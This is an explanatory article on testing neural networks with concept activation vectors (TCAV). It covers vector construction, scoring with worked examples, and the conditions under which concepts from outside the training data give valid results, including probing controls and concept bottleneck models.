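# Testing a neural network for concepts it was never trained on: when concept vectors from outside data are valid

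## Background: how a concept vector is made and scored

A concept vector is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents something a person can name, such as "striped" or "red". Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these vectors to test whether a concept affects a network's decisions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced the form that most later work uses, the concept activation vector (CAV), and a procedure for scoring it, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV).

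Kim and colleagues' recurring example is a network that recognises zebras. Nobody gave this network a "stripes" label during training, but an analyst can still collect pictures of striped things from any source and test whether stripes make the network more likely to answer "zebra". Kim and colleagues hold that the concept need not be known at training time. The next section examines the premises of this claim.

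The usual alternative at the time was the saliency map, which scores each pixel in a picture by how strongly the network's output reacts to it. Kim's conference slides, *Interpretability beyond feature attribution*, use a photograph that a network has classified as a cash machine to show why such a map can fall short. A person may want to know whether the human or the glasses in the picture mattered, and whether the same is true of other cash machine pictures. A saliency map has no entry for "glasses" and covers only one photograph.

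### Images, layers and class scores

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and assigns the picture to one category from a fixed list. In much of this literature, the list comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Its most widely used version has 1,000 object categories and 1,281,167 training images, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). The categories include "zebra" but not "striped".

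The network calculates in stages called layers, each of which combines the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The list of numbers that a layer produces for one image is the image's activation at that layer. In many image networks, a layer's output is a grid with a stack of numbers at each position, and the method lays these out as one long list. For the last such layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier, the grid is 7 by 7 with 2,048 numbers at each position. That makes 100,352 numbers, the size reported in *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025).

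The list can be read as coordinates, which makes each picture a point in a space with 100,352 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space.

The network outputs one number for each category, called the class score or logit, and its answer is the category with the highest logit. For a chosen layer in the middle of the network, f(x) is the activation of image x at that layer, and h is the function that the later layers compute from that activation to the zebra logit. The zebra logit of x is therefore h(f(x)). The method does not change f or h after training.

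### Making the vector

The analyst first collects a set of concept examples, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of negatives, which in the basic version are random photographs. The sets can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine when they tested which concepts mattered to the class "dumbbell", and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60.

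The analyst runs both piles through the network and records the activations at the chosen layer, which gives two clouds of points. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the clouds apart. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and labels the example "striped" if the total is above zero. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in more. The classifier's weights are the coordinates of the boundary's normal, a vector at right angles to it. The concept vector v is this normal, pointed towards the concept examples and scaled to length one.

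A vector made this way belongs to one layer of one network. The analyst has to record new activations and fit a new classifier for each additional layer.

A simpler method, which needs no classifier, is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the concept examples. Scaling the difference to length one gives the mean-difference vector. For example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, the striped pictures average (5, 4) and the random pictures average (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), so the mean-difference vector is (0.8, 0.6).

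Schmalwasser and colleagues computed both kinds of vector for a range of ImageNet networks. Their own vector runs from the average of all the pictures to the average of the concept examples, which is the same direction as the mean difference. Computing it was on average about 46 times faster than computing the classifier's normal, and the cosine similarity between the two was between 0.8 and 0.9 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). This is strong agreement in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions, where two arbitrary vectors are almost always close to perpendicular, but it still leaves an angle of roughly 26 to 37 degrees between them.

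The classifier's normal and the mean difference point the same way under fairly strict assumptions, chiefly that the points in each cloud scatter equally in all directions. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-dimensional toy example in which they differ. The concept shifts points along the horizontal axis, while unrelated noise spreads them along a slanted line. The classifier's normal tilts away from the noisy direction because that separates the clouds better, but the mean difference stays along the horizontal axis, which is the concept's direction.

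They then trained networks on three datasets in which they could add or remove the concept in an image, so they knew the direction in which the concept moved the activation. In every layer they examined, the mean difference was closer to that true direction, but the classifier separated the two groups better. The evidence on separation is mixed, since Schmalwasser and colleagues got slightly higher accuracy from their mean-based vector in all but one of the networks they compared. Scoring depends on the vector's direction, so the results on direction favour the mean difference for that step.

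### Scoring a class

Take a photograph of a zebra, x, and find its activation f(x). Move that activation a tiny step ε along the concept vector and let the rest of the network finish the calculation. The zebra logit goes up or down a little. The change per unit of step, as the step shrinks towards zero, is the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = limit as ε → 0 of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

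The gradient, ∇h(f(x)), is a list of how fast the zebra logit rises as each coordinate of the activation increases. The dot means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. The step changes the activation inside the network, not the photograph, and there may be no picture that would produce the shifted activation.

Sensitivity belongs to a single image. To get a figure for the whole class, Kim and colleagues take many zebra photographs and count:

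TCAV score = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

The method therefore uses two separate sets of images, which are easy to confuse. The analyst uses the concept examples and their negatives only to compute the vector v, and computes the gradients on images of the class under study. For example, the striped pictures can show only shirts and awnings, while the sensitivities all come from zebra photographs. This separation lets the analyst take concept examples from other sources, but it also means learning a direction from one group of points and applying it at another.

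Here is the full calculation for the two-number layer above, using the concept vector (0.8, 0.6) and invented gradients for four zebra photographs.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Conceptual sensitivity | Positive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 | yes |
| 3 | (−0.2, 1) | 0.44 | yes |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | no |

For image 2, the sum is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

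The score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so image 2 counts as much as image 1, even though image 2's sensitivity is an eighth as large. Kim and colleagues point this out and add that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude. Counting signs has a practical advantage, because doubling the length of the concept vector doubles every sensitivity but doesn't change the score.

A score near 1 means that a step towards the concept raises the class logit for nearly all images of the class, and a score near 0.5 means no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, interpret a low score as a strong negative effect. "Consistent" would be safer than "strong", since a thousand tiny negative sensitivities give the same score of 0 as a thousand large ones. Sensitivities of exactly zero also give 0, so a network whose zebra logit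 did not react to the concept at all would score 0, not 0.5.

Ignoring the size of the sensitivities also makes the score unstable. Suppose the analyst draws a new set of random photographs and the concept vector is now (0.6, 0.8), about 16 degrees from the old one. The four sensitivities become 0.6, −0.1, 0.68 and −0.2. Image 2's sensitivity has changed from positive to negative, so the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

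With only four images, each one has a large effect, but the problem persists at realistic sizes. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a concept vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random negatives, and that the variance of the sensitivities shrinks at the same rate. In their experiments, however, the variance of the scores often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, because its sign keeps flipping however precisely the analyst estimates the vector. They recommend learning several vectors from different random negatives and averaging the scores. Kim and colleagues had already included this kind of repetition in their significance test against chance.

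*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing each yes-or-no vote with a number between 0 and 1 that rises smoothly with the sensitivity and equals one half when the sensitivity is zero. An image's vote is Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution and α sets how steep the rise is. With α = 5, the four images above contribute about 1.00, 0.69, 0.99 and 0.01, which average 0.67. The rotated vector gives 0.62, so the small rotation that lowered the original score by 0.25 lowers this one by about 0.05. But most published results use the original count, so "TCAV score" below means the share of images with positive sensitivity.

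Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for a software library, uses 120 striped pictures from a public collection of textures, 120 random ImageNet photographs as negatives, and 50 zebra photographs that appear in neither set. The network is GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier that Kim and colleagues also studied. (The tutorial replaces the plain gradient with an average of gradients between a neutral reference and the image, a common refinement.) The score for stripes was 1.0 at three layers. With a second set of random photographs it was 0.98, 1.0 and 0.98, which means that the sign changed for one of the 50 zebra photographs at two of the layers. The magnitudes, which the tutorial also reports, changed far more. At the middle layer the magnitude was 2.20 with one set of negatives and 1.08 with the other, while the score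 stayed at 1.0.

### Relative concept vectors

The negatives can also be pictures of related concepts instead of random photographs. Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair in Kim and colleagues' example, tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. A vector for "striped" learned against random photographs will probably point partly towards whatever stripes share with dots and meshes, since most random photographs show no bold pattern. To get a vector for stripes in particular, the analyst uses striped pictures as the concept examples and a combined set of dotted and meshed pictures as the negatives. The result is a relative concept vector. Kim and colleagues used such vectors in many of their experiments, including the one on zebras.

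In the two-number layer, let the striped pictures average (5, 4) as before, and let the dotted and meshed pictures together average (5, 1). All three textures have a high first number, which the random pictures lacked, but only the stripes have a high second number. The mean difference is now (0, 3), so the relative concept vector is (0, 1). The sensitivities for the same four zebra images become 0, −0.5, 1 and 0.5. Two of the four are positive, so the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

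The network and the zebra photographs are the same for both vectors. Image 1 had the highest sensitivity under the first vector, but all of it came from the number that any pattern raises. The first score measures whether moving from an average photograph towards a striped one favours "zebra", while the second measures whether moving from other textures towards stripes does. If a network relied on bold patterns of every kind, stripes could score high on the first and show no consistent effect on the second.

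Every concept vector is defined relative to a reference group. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) makes this explicit by defining a vector as running from the activations of one concept to those of another, so a set of random photographs is one more possible reference group. Current methods use different groups. *ConEx* (2026), for instance, uses mean-difference vectors whose reference group, or negatives, consists of examples of the other concepts under study, so adding a concept to the list can change the vectors of all the others. Two scores for "striped" are comparable only if their vectors were made with the same kind of negatives.

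## What it means for a concept to lie outside the training data

Kim and colleagues hold that concepts need not be known at training time. They also describe concepts as "not constrained to input features or training data", because the analyst can define them with new examples. The claim in Captum's tutorial on film reviews is narrower, namely that the concept examples need not belong to the training or test set.

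A concept can lie outside the training data in four senses:

- The concept is not one of the labels.
- The example images were not in the training set.
- The example images come from a different distribution, meaning a different kind of data.
- The concept never occurred in any training input.

Having no label, being absent from the training images, and being represented by pictures from outside the training set are separate conditions. A concept with no label can still appear in thousands of training images, and an analyst can use new pictures to represent a labelled concept.

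### Concepts without a label

Stripes appear in many of the photographs used to train an ImageNet classifier, and are outside its training data only in the sense that they have no label. In *Attribute Learning in Large-Scale Datasets*, Russakovsky and Fei-Fei (2010) list zebras, raccoons, tigers, lionfish, watermelons and fabric as striped things in the full ImageNet collection, and point out that nothing in the collection's structure connects them. Training on images that contain stripes doesn't establish whether the network learned to encode them.

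Russakovsky and Fei-Fei's project also produced some of the missing labels. ImageNet's *Download the Object Attributes* offers annotations of 25 attributes, including "striped", for about 400 categories, with 25 images per category. An ordinary ImageNet classifier trains on the category names and never uses these annotations. The annotations also show how loose a word like "striped" is. Three workers judged each image, and Russakovsky and Fei-Fei counted it as striped only if all three agreed. By that rule, at most half of the zebra photographs were striped. They attribute this to noise in the workers' answers, but it means that an analyst who picks concept examples is also deciding what "striped" means.

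Kim and colleagues write that none of the concepts they tested on two ImageNet networks was a class label. This is wrong for one of their main examples, the finding that the concept "Siberian husky" matters to the class "dogsled". ImageNet's official category list, *1000 synsets for Task 2 (same as in ILSVRC2012)*, includes "Siberian husky", which the organisers added in 2012, before either network existed. The list also includes bolo ties, Windsor ties and bow ties, which Kim and colleagues test in an appendix as concepts for the class "suit". Perhaps they meant that no concept was the same as the class being tested, which is true in these cases.

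The mistake barely affects the general claim, since "red", "striped" and "arms" really are missing from the list, but it makes the husky result weaker evidence for that claim. A network with a husky label computes its husky logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer before the output. Those weights already form a husky direction, and training adjusted them until the logit separated huskies from everything else. The network had no label for stripes, so training did not fit a stripes direction in this way.

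### New pictures and new kinds of picture

The dumbbell test used new example images from a search engine. Kim and colleagues had reason to test for arms because Mordvintsev and colleagues had earlier generated a picture that strongly activated a dumbbell neuron, and the picture showed an arm holding the weight. This suggests that arms were common in the training photographs of dumbbells, although "arm" was not a label.

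New images of a familiar kind are a mild departure from the training data. The photographs in a classifier's ordinary test set are also new to it, and a classifier that failed on those would be useless. (ImageNet's photographs came from the web too, so a search engine could return a training picture without the analyst noticing.)

Examples from a different distribution are further from the training data. Captum's striped pictures come from a texture collection, where the pattern is the subject, while most ImageNet photographs show an object in a setting. In the film-review tutorial, the examples of the concept "positive adjective" are words such as "amazing" and "great", but the network trained on reviews.

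In a more extreme case, Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. To make examples of the concept "caption", they kept the caption and randomly shuffled the other pixels. The training data contained captions, but none surrounded by shuffled pixels.

### A symbol that no training image contains

Suppose someone invents a symbol today, a spiral crossed by three thick bars. An analyst wants to know whether the symbol affects the zebra predictions of a network trained ten years ago. She prints it on 60 white cards and photographs them, then photographs 60 blank cards as negatives.

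At the ResNet50 layer described earlier, the network turns each of the 120 photographs into an activation of 100,352 numbers. In a space that large, a flat boundary can split 120 points into any two groups, unless the points are specially arranged. The linear classifier will therefore separate the pictures it was fitted to, whether or not the network has anything that corresponds to the symbol. It will probably do well on held-out cards too, because a trained image network responds to dark bars and curves. If the zebra logit then rises along the resulting vector for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

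The vector probably points towards thick dark bars, which resemble stripes. No zebra photograph contains this symbol, so the analyst should not conclude that the network recognises zebras partly by it. She could check what the vector represents by replacing the blank cards with cards that show the same spiral and bars in other arrangements. If the new classifier does no better than chance on held-out cards, she has no evidence that the layer distinguishes the symbol from its parts.

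She could sensibly ask instead whether pasting the symbol onto a photograph of a horse would raise the zebra logit. A network responds in some way to every input, so she can measure this directly. But the result would describe how the network reacts to a new kind of picture, and would not explain why it classifies ordinary zebra photographs as zebras.

A network may still be able to represent a concept that appears in none of its training images. For example, even if no training image shows purple stripes, a layer with one direction for purple and another for stripes could encode the combination. An invented symbol is a harder case because its identity depends on how its parts are arranged.

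| Concept and examples | Is it a class label? | Were the example images in the training set? | Are they a different kind of data? | Did the concept occur in training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siberian husky, photographs of dogs | yes | possibly | no | yes |
| Arms, 30 search-engine pictures | no | probably not | slightly | almost certainly |
| Stripes, pictures from a texture collection | no | no | yes | yes |
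| Invented symbol, photographs of cards | no | no | yes | no |

Kim and colleagues tested the ImageNet networks for colours, textures, objects, gender and race, all of which appear in web photographs. Their experiments therefore support the claim for unlabelled concepts and new examples, but not for concepts absent from the training images. The phrase "not constrained to training data" could easily be read to include those concepts too.

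### Five premises

An analyst who starts with pictures of striped things and ends with "stripes matter to this network's zebra decisions" relies on five premises:

1. The network can compute an activation for any input.
2. The chosen layer encodes the concept linearly, so that the presence of the concept moves activations along a particular direction.
3. The concept examples and the negatives differ only in the concept.
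4. The direction means the same thing at the images under explanation as it does at the concept examples.
5. Sensitivity along the direction shows that the network uses the concept.

The first premise is true because f is a fixed calculation that returns numbers for any picture in the right format, whether it shows a zebra, an invented symbol or pure noise. Activations for two groups of pictures are enough to compute a mean-difference vector and a score, unless the two averages are exactly equal. Kim and colleagues warn that a random set of images "will still produce a CAV".

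Scaling the vector to length one also removes the size of the difference between the groups. If the striped pictures in the two-number layer from the previous section had averaged (1.0004, 1.0003) instead of (5, 4), they would have differed from the random pictures' average of (1, 1) by only (0.0004, 0.0003), but the concept vector would still be (0.8, 0.6). The four zebra photographs would keep the same sensitivities and the score of 0.75.

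The invented symbol could still pass Kim and colleagues' significance test. The test rejects a concept whose scores average near 0.5 over many sets of random negatives, but the symbol's vector may point towards dark bars whichever set is used.

#### Linear encoding

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that methods such as TCAV rely on the network having learned the concept by itself and can fail when it hasn't. Kim, who developed TCAV with colleagues, is one of the co-authors, so the criticism doesn't come from opponents of the method.

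A layer can also encode a concept in a way that no single direction captures. For example, the striped pictures might form two clusters on opposite sides of the plain ones. Chen, Covert and Lee list this among the method's drawbacks in their university lecture *Concept-based explanations* (2022). *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) represents a concept by a region of activation space instead of a direction. This relaxes the assumption that a flat boundary separates the two groups, as *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) explains. Using a region does not help if the layer does not encode the concept at all.

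#### A clean contrast

The formal set-up in *Concept Activation Regions* requires the concept to be present in every concept example and absent from every negative example. This is weaker than the third premise. If the concept is stripes, photos of striped shirts and plain landscapes meet the requirement, but they also differ in whether they show clothing.

The effect on the vector is easy to calculate in a simple model, where each feature of a picture adds a fixed shift to its activation:

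f(x) = b + c(x)u + g(x)w

Here b is a constant, c(x) is 1 if picture x is striped and 0 if not, and u is the shift that stripes cause. Likewise, g(x) is 1 if the picture has some other feature, and w is the shift which that feature causes. Averaging each group and subtracting gives

mean difference = u + (p − q)w

where p is the share of concept examples with the other feature and q is the share of negatives with it. If p and q are equal, the mean difference is u, the shift that stripes cause. If they differ, part of w is mixed in.

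The two-number layer fits this model. Let the other feature be a bold pattern of any kind, with b = (1, 1), u = (0, 3) and w = (4, 0). All the striped pictures have a bold pattern and the random photographs have none, so p − q = 1 and the mean difference is (4, 3). With dotted and meshed pictures as the negatives, p − q = 0 and the mean difference is (0, 3). This is why relative concept vectors can isolate stripes. The analyst doesn't need pairs of pictures that are identical except for the stripes, as long as everything else that affects the layer is equally common in both groups. (The direction of a linear classifier's normal depends on the scatter of the points as well, so equal shares alone don't guarantee it.)

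#### The same meaning at other images

The analyst learns the direction from one set of pictures and applies it to another. In the additive model this is harmless, because stripes cause the same shift u in every picture. A real network combines features in more complicated ways, and stripes on cloth may shift the activation in a different direction from stripes on an animal's coat. This is one reason to prefer concept examples that resemble the training data. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) criticises research on concept-based methods for ignoring the choice of dataset behind the explanations.

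#### From sensitivity to use

Conceptual sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny step, and Chen and colleagues warn that small changes may not be meaningful. Suppose a zebra logit depends only on the amount of striping, s. It equals 10s until s reaches 1, then stays at 10. A typical zebra has s = 1.2, so a small step towards more stripes changes nothing and the sensitivity is zero. A class made up of such zebras therefore gets a TCAV score of 0, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit from 10 to 0.

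The reverse error is also possible. The logit may rise when the activation moves along the vector, even though no change to a real picture would move the activation in that direction.

#### Which premises are at risk

If any of the last four premises fails, the analyst still gets a normal-looking vector and score. How much she should worry about this depends on the sense in which the concept is outside the training data.

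A missing label removes one reason to expect linear encoding but doesn't affect the other premises. New pictures of a familiar kind add little risk. Pictures from a different distribution make a clean contrast less certain, because a classifier may tell texture close-ups from ImageNet photographs by framing or sharpness alone. They also make it less certain that the direction has the same meaning for zebra photographs. If the concept never occurred in training, the analyst has little reason to expect the layer to encode it, and it can't have been among the features the network learned to use.

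### Networks that train on concept labels

A concept bottleneck model is a network that learns named concepts during training. In Koh and colleagues' version, one part of the network, g, turns the input into k numbers, one for each concept. Another part, f, computes the answer from those k numbers alone. Each training example needs an input, a correct answer and a full set of concept labels. In what Koh and colleagues call the joint version, training minimises

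error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts count. A user of the finished model can overwrite a concept value, such as "bone spur", and see how the answer changes.

Koh and colleagues built such models for 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 clinical concepts and for 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The models lost little or no accuracy compared with ordinary networks. On the X-rays, the joint model's root-mean-square error in the severity grade was 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5%.

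They also fitted linear models to the trained ordinary networks' activations to recover the concepts, much as an analyst makes a concept vector. These linear models got the bird attributes wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. On the X-rays, the error in the concept values was 0.680, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the bottleneck models. So a network can do well at a task even if the concepts experts use for it can't easily be read from its activations.

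The concept labels therefore help with two of the premises. Training pushes the network to encode each concept in its own number, and the answer can depend only on those numbers. But the labels don't guarantee a clean contrast, because if bone spurs usually occur with some other mark on the X-ray, the model can learn the mark instead. Koh and colleagues note that such a model could still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

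Bottleneck models take more work than TCAV. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020) objects that they need concept annotations for all the training data and that someone has to know the concepts beforehand. Chen and colleagues also note that a bottleneck model needs annotations for all training samples, while TCAV needs them for only some. A person still has to prepare labelled images for each concept in TCAV, as *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out, but there is less to label and it can be done later.

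Newer bottleneck models have narrowed the difference. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) generates concept labels afterwards, for around 1,000 samples per concept. *AnyBottle* (2026) needs only a trained network, which it leaves unchanged, and a pool of concepts discovered without labels. The pool can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recurring patterns. But an analyst who wants to test for arms can use such a pool only if it contains arms, whereas with TCAV she can collect 30 pictures of arms.

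### What the claim makes possible

An analyst can think of a question after a network is trained and test it without retraining the network. In the dumbbell case, Kim and colleagues noticed something in one generated picture and then tested for it across a whole class.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe) using photographs of the retina. The network outputs only a grade, but the analyst can test it for the signs that doctors look for. Aneurysms had a relatively high score for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. This was consistent with the network's errors, since it often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

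Fairness questions often require testing concepts that are not among the training labels, because a network can be sensitive to gender or race without having a label for either. Kim and colleagues found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to ImageNet's "apron" class. They also confirmed an earlier observation that linked ping-pong balls to one racial group. Such concepts are hard to isolate, since photographs of women and men may also differ in clothing, setting and pose.

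The method needs no retraining, so an analyst can apply it to a network already in use, but she needs access to the network's activations and gradients. Someone who can only upload pictures to a company's classifier and read its predictions can't compute a concept vector from that network.

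## Whether the network encodes the concept

The second premise is that the chosen layer encodes the concept along a direction. Training adjusts a zebra classifier's weights only to reduce errors in predicting class names, so any direction for stripes would be a by-product.

There is good reason to expect a network to encode a concept that helps predict the labels. The zebra logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last layer before the output, so it can separate zebras from horses only if those numbers differ between the two animals. Stripes are the most obvious difference between them, so changing the earlier weights to make some combination of those numbers rise with stripes will reduce the errors. The same combination can help with tigers. By this argument, the network may not retain properties that are useless for its task, even if they are common in the training pictures.

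### Objects in a network trained on scenes

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied a network trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. None of the training labels were for objects.

They first took photographs in which people had outlined every object. From each photograph, they repeatedly removed whichever object or region lowered the network's score for the correct scene least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained at the end in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. The bookcase remained in 96% of the bookstores.

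They then looked at the 256 units in the last layer whose output is still a grid. Each unit produces one number at every grid position, so it can respond to the same thing anywhere in the picture. For each unit, paid workers saw the 60 pictures that activated it most, with the relevant regions marked, and named what those regions had in common. By this measure 141 units detected objects, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps.

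Across object types, the number of units for an object correlated more strongly with the number of scenes for which it was the single best clue (0.84) than with its frequency in scene photographs (0.54). So an analyst has more reason to expect the network to encode a concept that helps separate the classes than one that merely appears in many training pictures.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers' descriptions with a measurement. It compared the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5% with the places where people had labelled a concept. If the overlap divided by the combined area exceeded 0.04, the unit counted as a detector for that concept. Detectors in the early layers were mostly for colours and textures, and the last layer had more detectors for objects and their parts.

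They also tested a network trained to colour in colourless images. As one would expect, it had almost no colour detectors. This is close to a real example of a concept that never occurred in the training inputs.

A unit that detects lamps is a concept direction that lies along a single coordinate axis, but concept vectors can point in any direction. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 coordinates, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated activations contained the same information. A linear classifier could separate the rotated activations as well as the originals because it isn't limited to the axes. The lack of a "striped" unit is therefore weak evidence that a layer has no direction for stripes.

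There is similar evidence from newer networks. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) describes units for visual concepts outside the vocabulary on which a model of infant learning was trained, though it warns that some of the unit labels may be spurious.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) bases its evidence on linear classifiers instead of units. It studied DINOv3, a general-purpose image network, after further training to tell individual animals apart. Classifiers fitted to the network's activations could predict an animal's sex and age, neither of which was a training label. On animals not used to fit the classifiers, the AUROC was 0.91 for sex and 0.89 for age. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. These figures don't separate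 what the further training added from what DINOv3 already encoded.

The mean-difference vector reached only 0.77 for sex, which agrees with Pahde and colleagues' results on separation. An analyst who uses only the mean difference to check whether a network encodes a concept could therefore miss an encoding that exists.

### Accuracy by layer

The accuracy of the classifier behind a concept vector also measures how well a layer separates the concept. Kim and colleagues fitted such classifiers at each layer and tested them on held-out pictures, one third as many as they used for fitting. Accuracy was high throughout the network for colours and rose in the later layers for more abstract concepts, such as objects and people.

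A later layer can't contain information about a picture that the earlier layers lacked, because it is calculated entirely from them. The pixels already contain all the information about whether a picture shows a person. But people differ in size, position and clothing, so no weighted sum of pixel values separates pictures with people from pictures without them. The layers rearrange the information until a flat boundary can separate the two groups fairly well. Colour needs little rearranging, since a red picture already has high values in the red channel.

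The right layer to test therefore depends on the concept. An analyst who tests for "arms" in an early layer may find nothing even though the network encodes arms in a later one. Kim and colleagues treat the accuracies as a rough guide to where the network learns each concept. The results from untrained networks, described below, make it doubtful that the network learns colours.

### Why separating the fitted examples proves nothing

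Accuracy counts as evidence only if it comes from held-out examples. Suppose a layer has d numbers and the analyst has n pictures with activations z₁ to zₙ. She gives each picture a label y, which is 1 for "striped" and −1 for "not striped". The linear classifier separates the pictures perfectly if its weights w and constant b satisfy

w · zᵢ + b = yᵢ for every picture i

This is a set of n equations with d + 1 unknowns. If there are at least as many unknowns as equations, and the points are not specially arranged (three on one line, for example), a solution exists for every choice of labels.

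A linear classifier on a two-number layer has three unknowns, two weights and a constant, so it can separate three pictures. For example, if the pictures are at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only the first is striped, the weights (−2, −2) and the constant 1 give totals of 1, −1 and −1, so only the striped picture has a positive total. Every other labelling of these three pictures also has a solution. This fails with a fourth picture at (1, 1), because no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from (1, 0) and (0, 1).

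In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted classifiers for 148 object concepts in a late layer of ResNet50, each with 50 pictures of the concept and 50 negatives. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable. The layer has 100,352 numbers, so fitting each classifier means solving 100 equations, one per picture, with 100,353 unknowns. Any labelling of the 100 pictures would almost certainly have been separable, even one chosen by coin toss. Averaging over the grid positions would leave 2,048 numbers, which is still about 20 times the number of pictures.

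The vector is also underdetermined because, with more unknowns than pictures, many different boundaries fit the pictures perfectly. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that different fitting algorithms can produce different boundaries.

### Held-out accuracy

A classifier fitted to random labels should be right about half the time on a balanced set of new pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested each of their classifiers on 100 new pictures with the concept and 100 without it, and the average accuracy was 81%. The layer must therefore contain information that correlates with these concepts, although this could be information about something that often appears with the concept, which the next section discusses.

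Held-out accuracy is imprecise when the test set is small. With 200 test pictures, an accuracy of 81% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If an analyst has only 30 concept examples and 30 negatives and splits them in Kim and colleagues' proportion, she has 45 pictures for fitting and 15 for testing. A classifier that guessed at random would get 10 or more of the 15 right about 15% of the time. She can reduce this imprecision by repeating the split many times and averaging the results.

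The held-out photographs also need to be independent of the fitted ones. A network that has learned to recognise individual animals will produce similar activations for two photographs of the same lion. If one is in the fitted set and the other is in the held-out set, the classifier can get the sex right by matching the lion. The AUROC figures for sex and age above therefore come from animals that were not in the fitted set. On the fitted set, AUROC reached 1.00.

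### Untrained networks and arbitrary labels

High held-out accuracy shows that a linear classifier can recover the concept from the layer, but not that training put the concept there. To test whether training did, the analyst can fit the same classifier to the activations of a network with the same structure but random weights.

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports such a test on two common image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, using artificial pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture. Classifiers could decode colour perfectly from the last grid layer of an untrained AlexNet, and from an untrained ResNet-50. On a second set of pictures, classifiers identified shape and texture with over 60% accuracy in AlexNet and about 25% in ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

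Random weights don't destroy much information. Each unit in an untrained network mixes nearby pixel values in a fixed, arbitrary way, so red pictures and blue pictures still give different results. The high accuracy for colours throughout Kim and colleagues' networks is therefore poor evidence that training taught them anything about colour. The rise in accuracy for people and objects is harder to explain without training, but an untrained baseline for those concepts would strengthen the evidence that training caused it.

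A high baseline is no reason to reject a concept, because the second premise requires only that the layer encodes it. A trained network may well use the redness of fire engines, even if an untrained network would also have preserved it. The baseline matters when an analyst wants to infer from "the layer encodes red" that "the network learned red because red is useful".

Another control keeps the trained network and changes the labels. It comes from research on language models, where a classifier fitted to activations is called a probe. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) because they worried that a probe could get high accuracy by learning the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode.

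Suppose the real task is to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) sets out how to build the matching control task. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label and then applies it wherever the word occurs. If "walk" draws the label "adverb", it is an adverb throughout the fitted text and the held-out text. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

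selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on this kind of word labelling, which is one argument for using a linear classifier to derive a concept vector.

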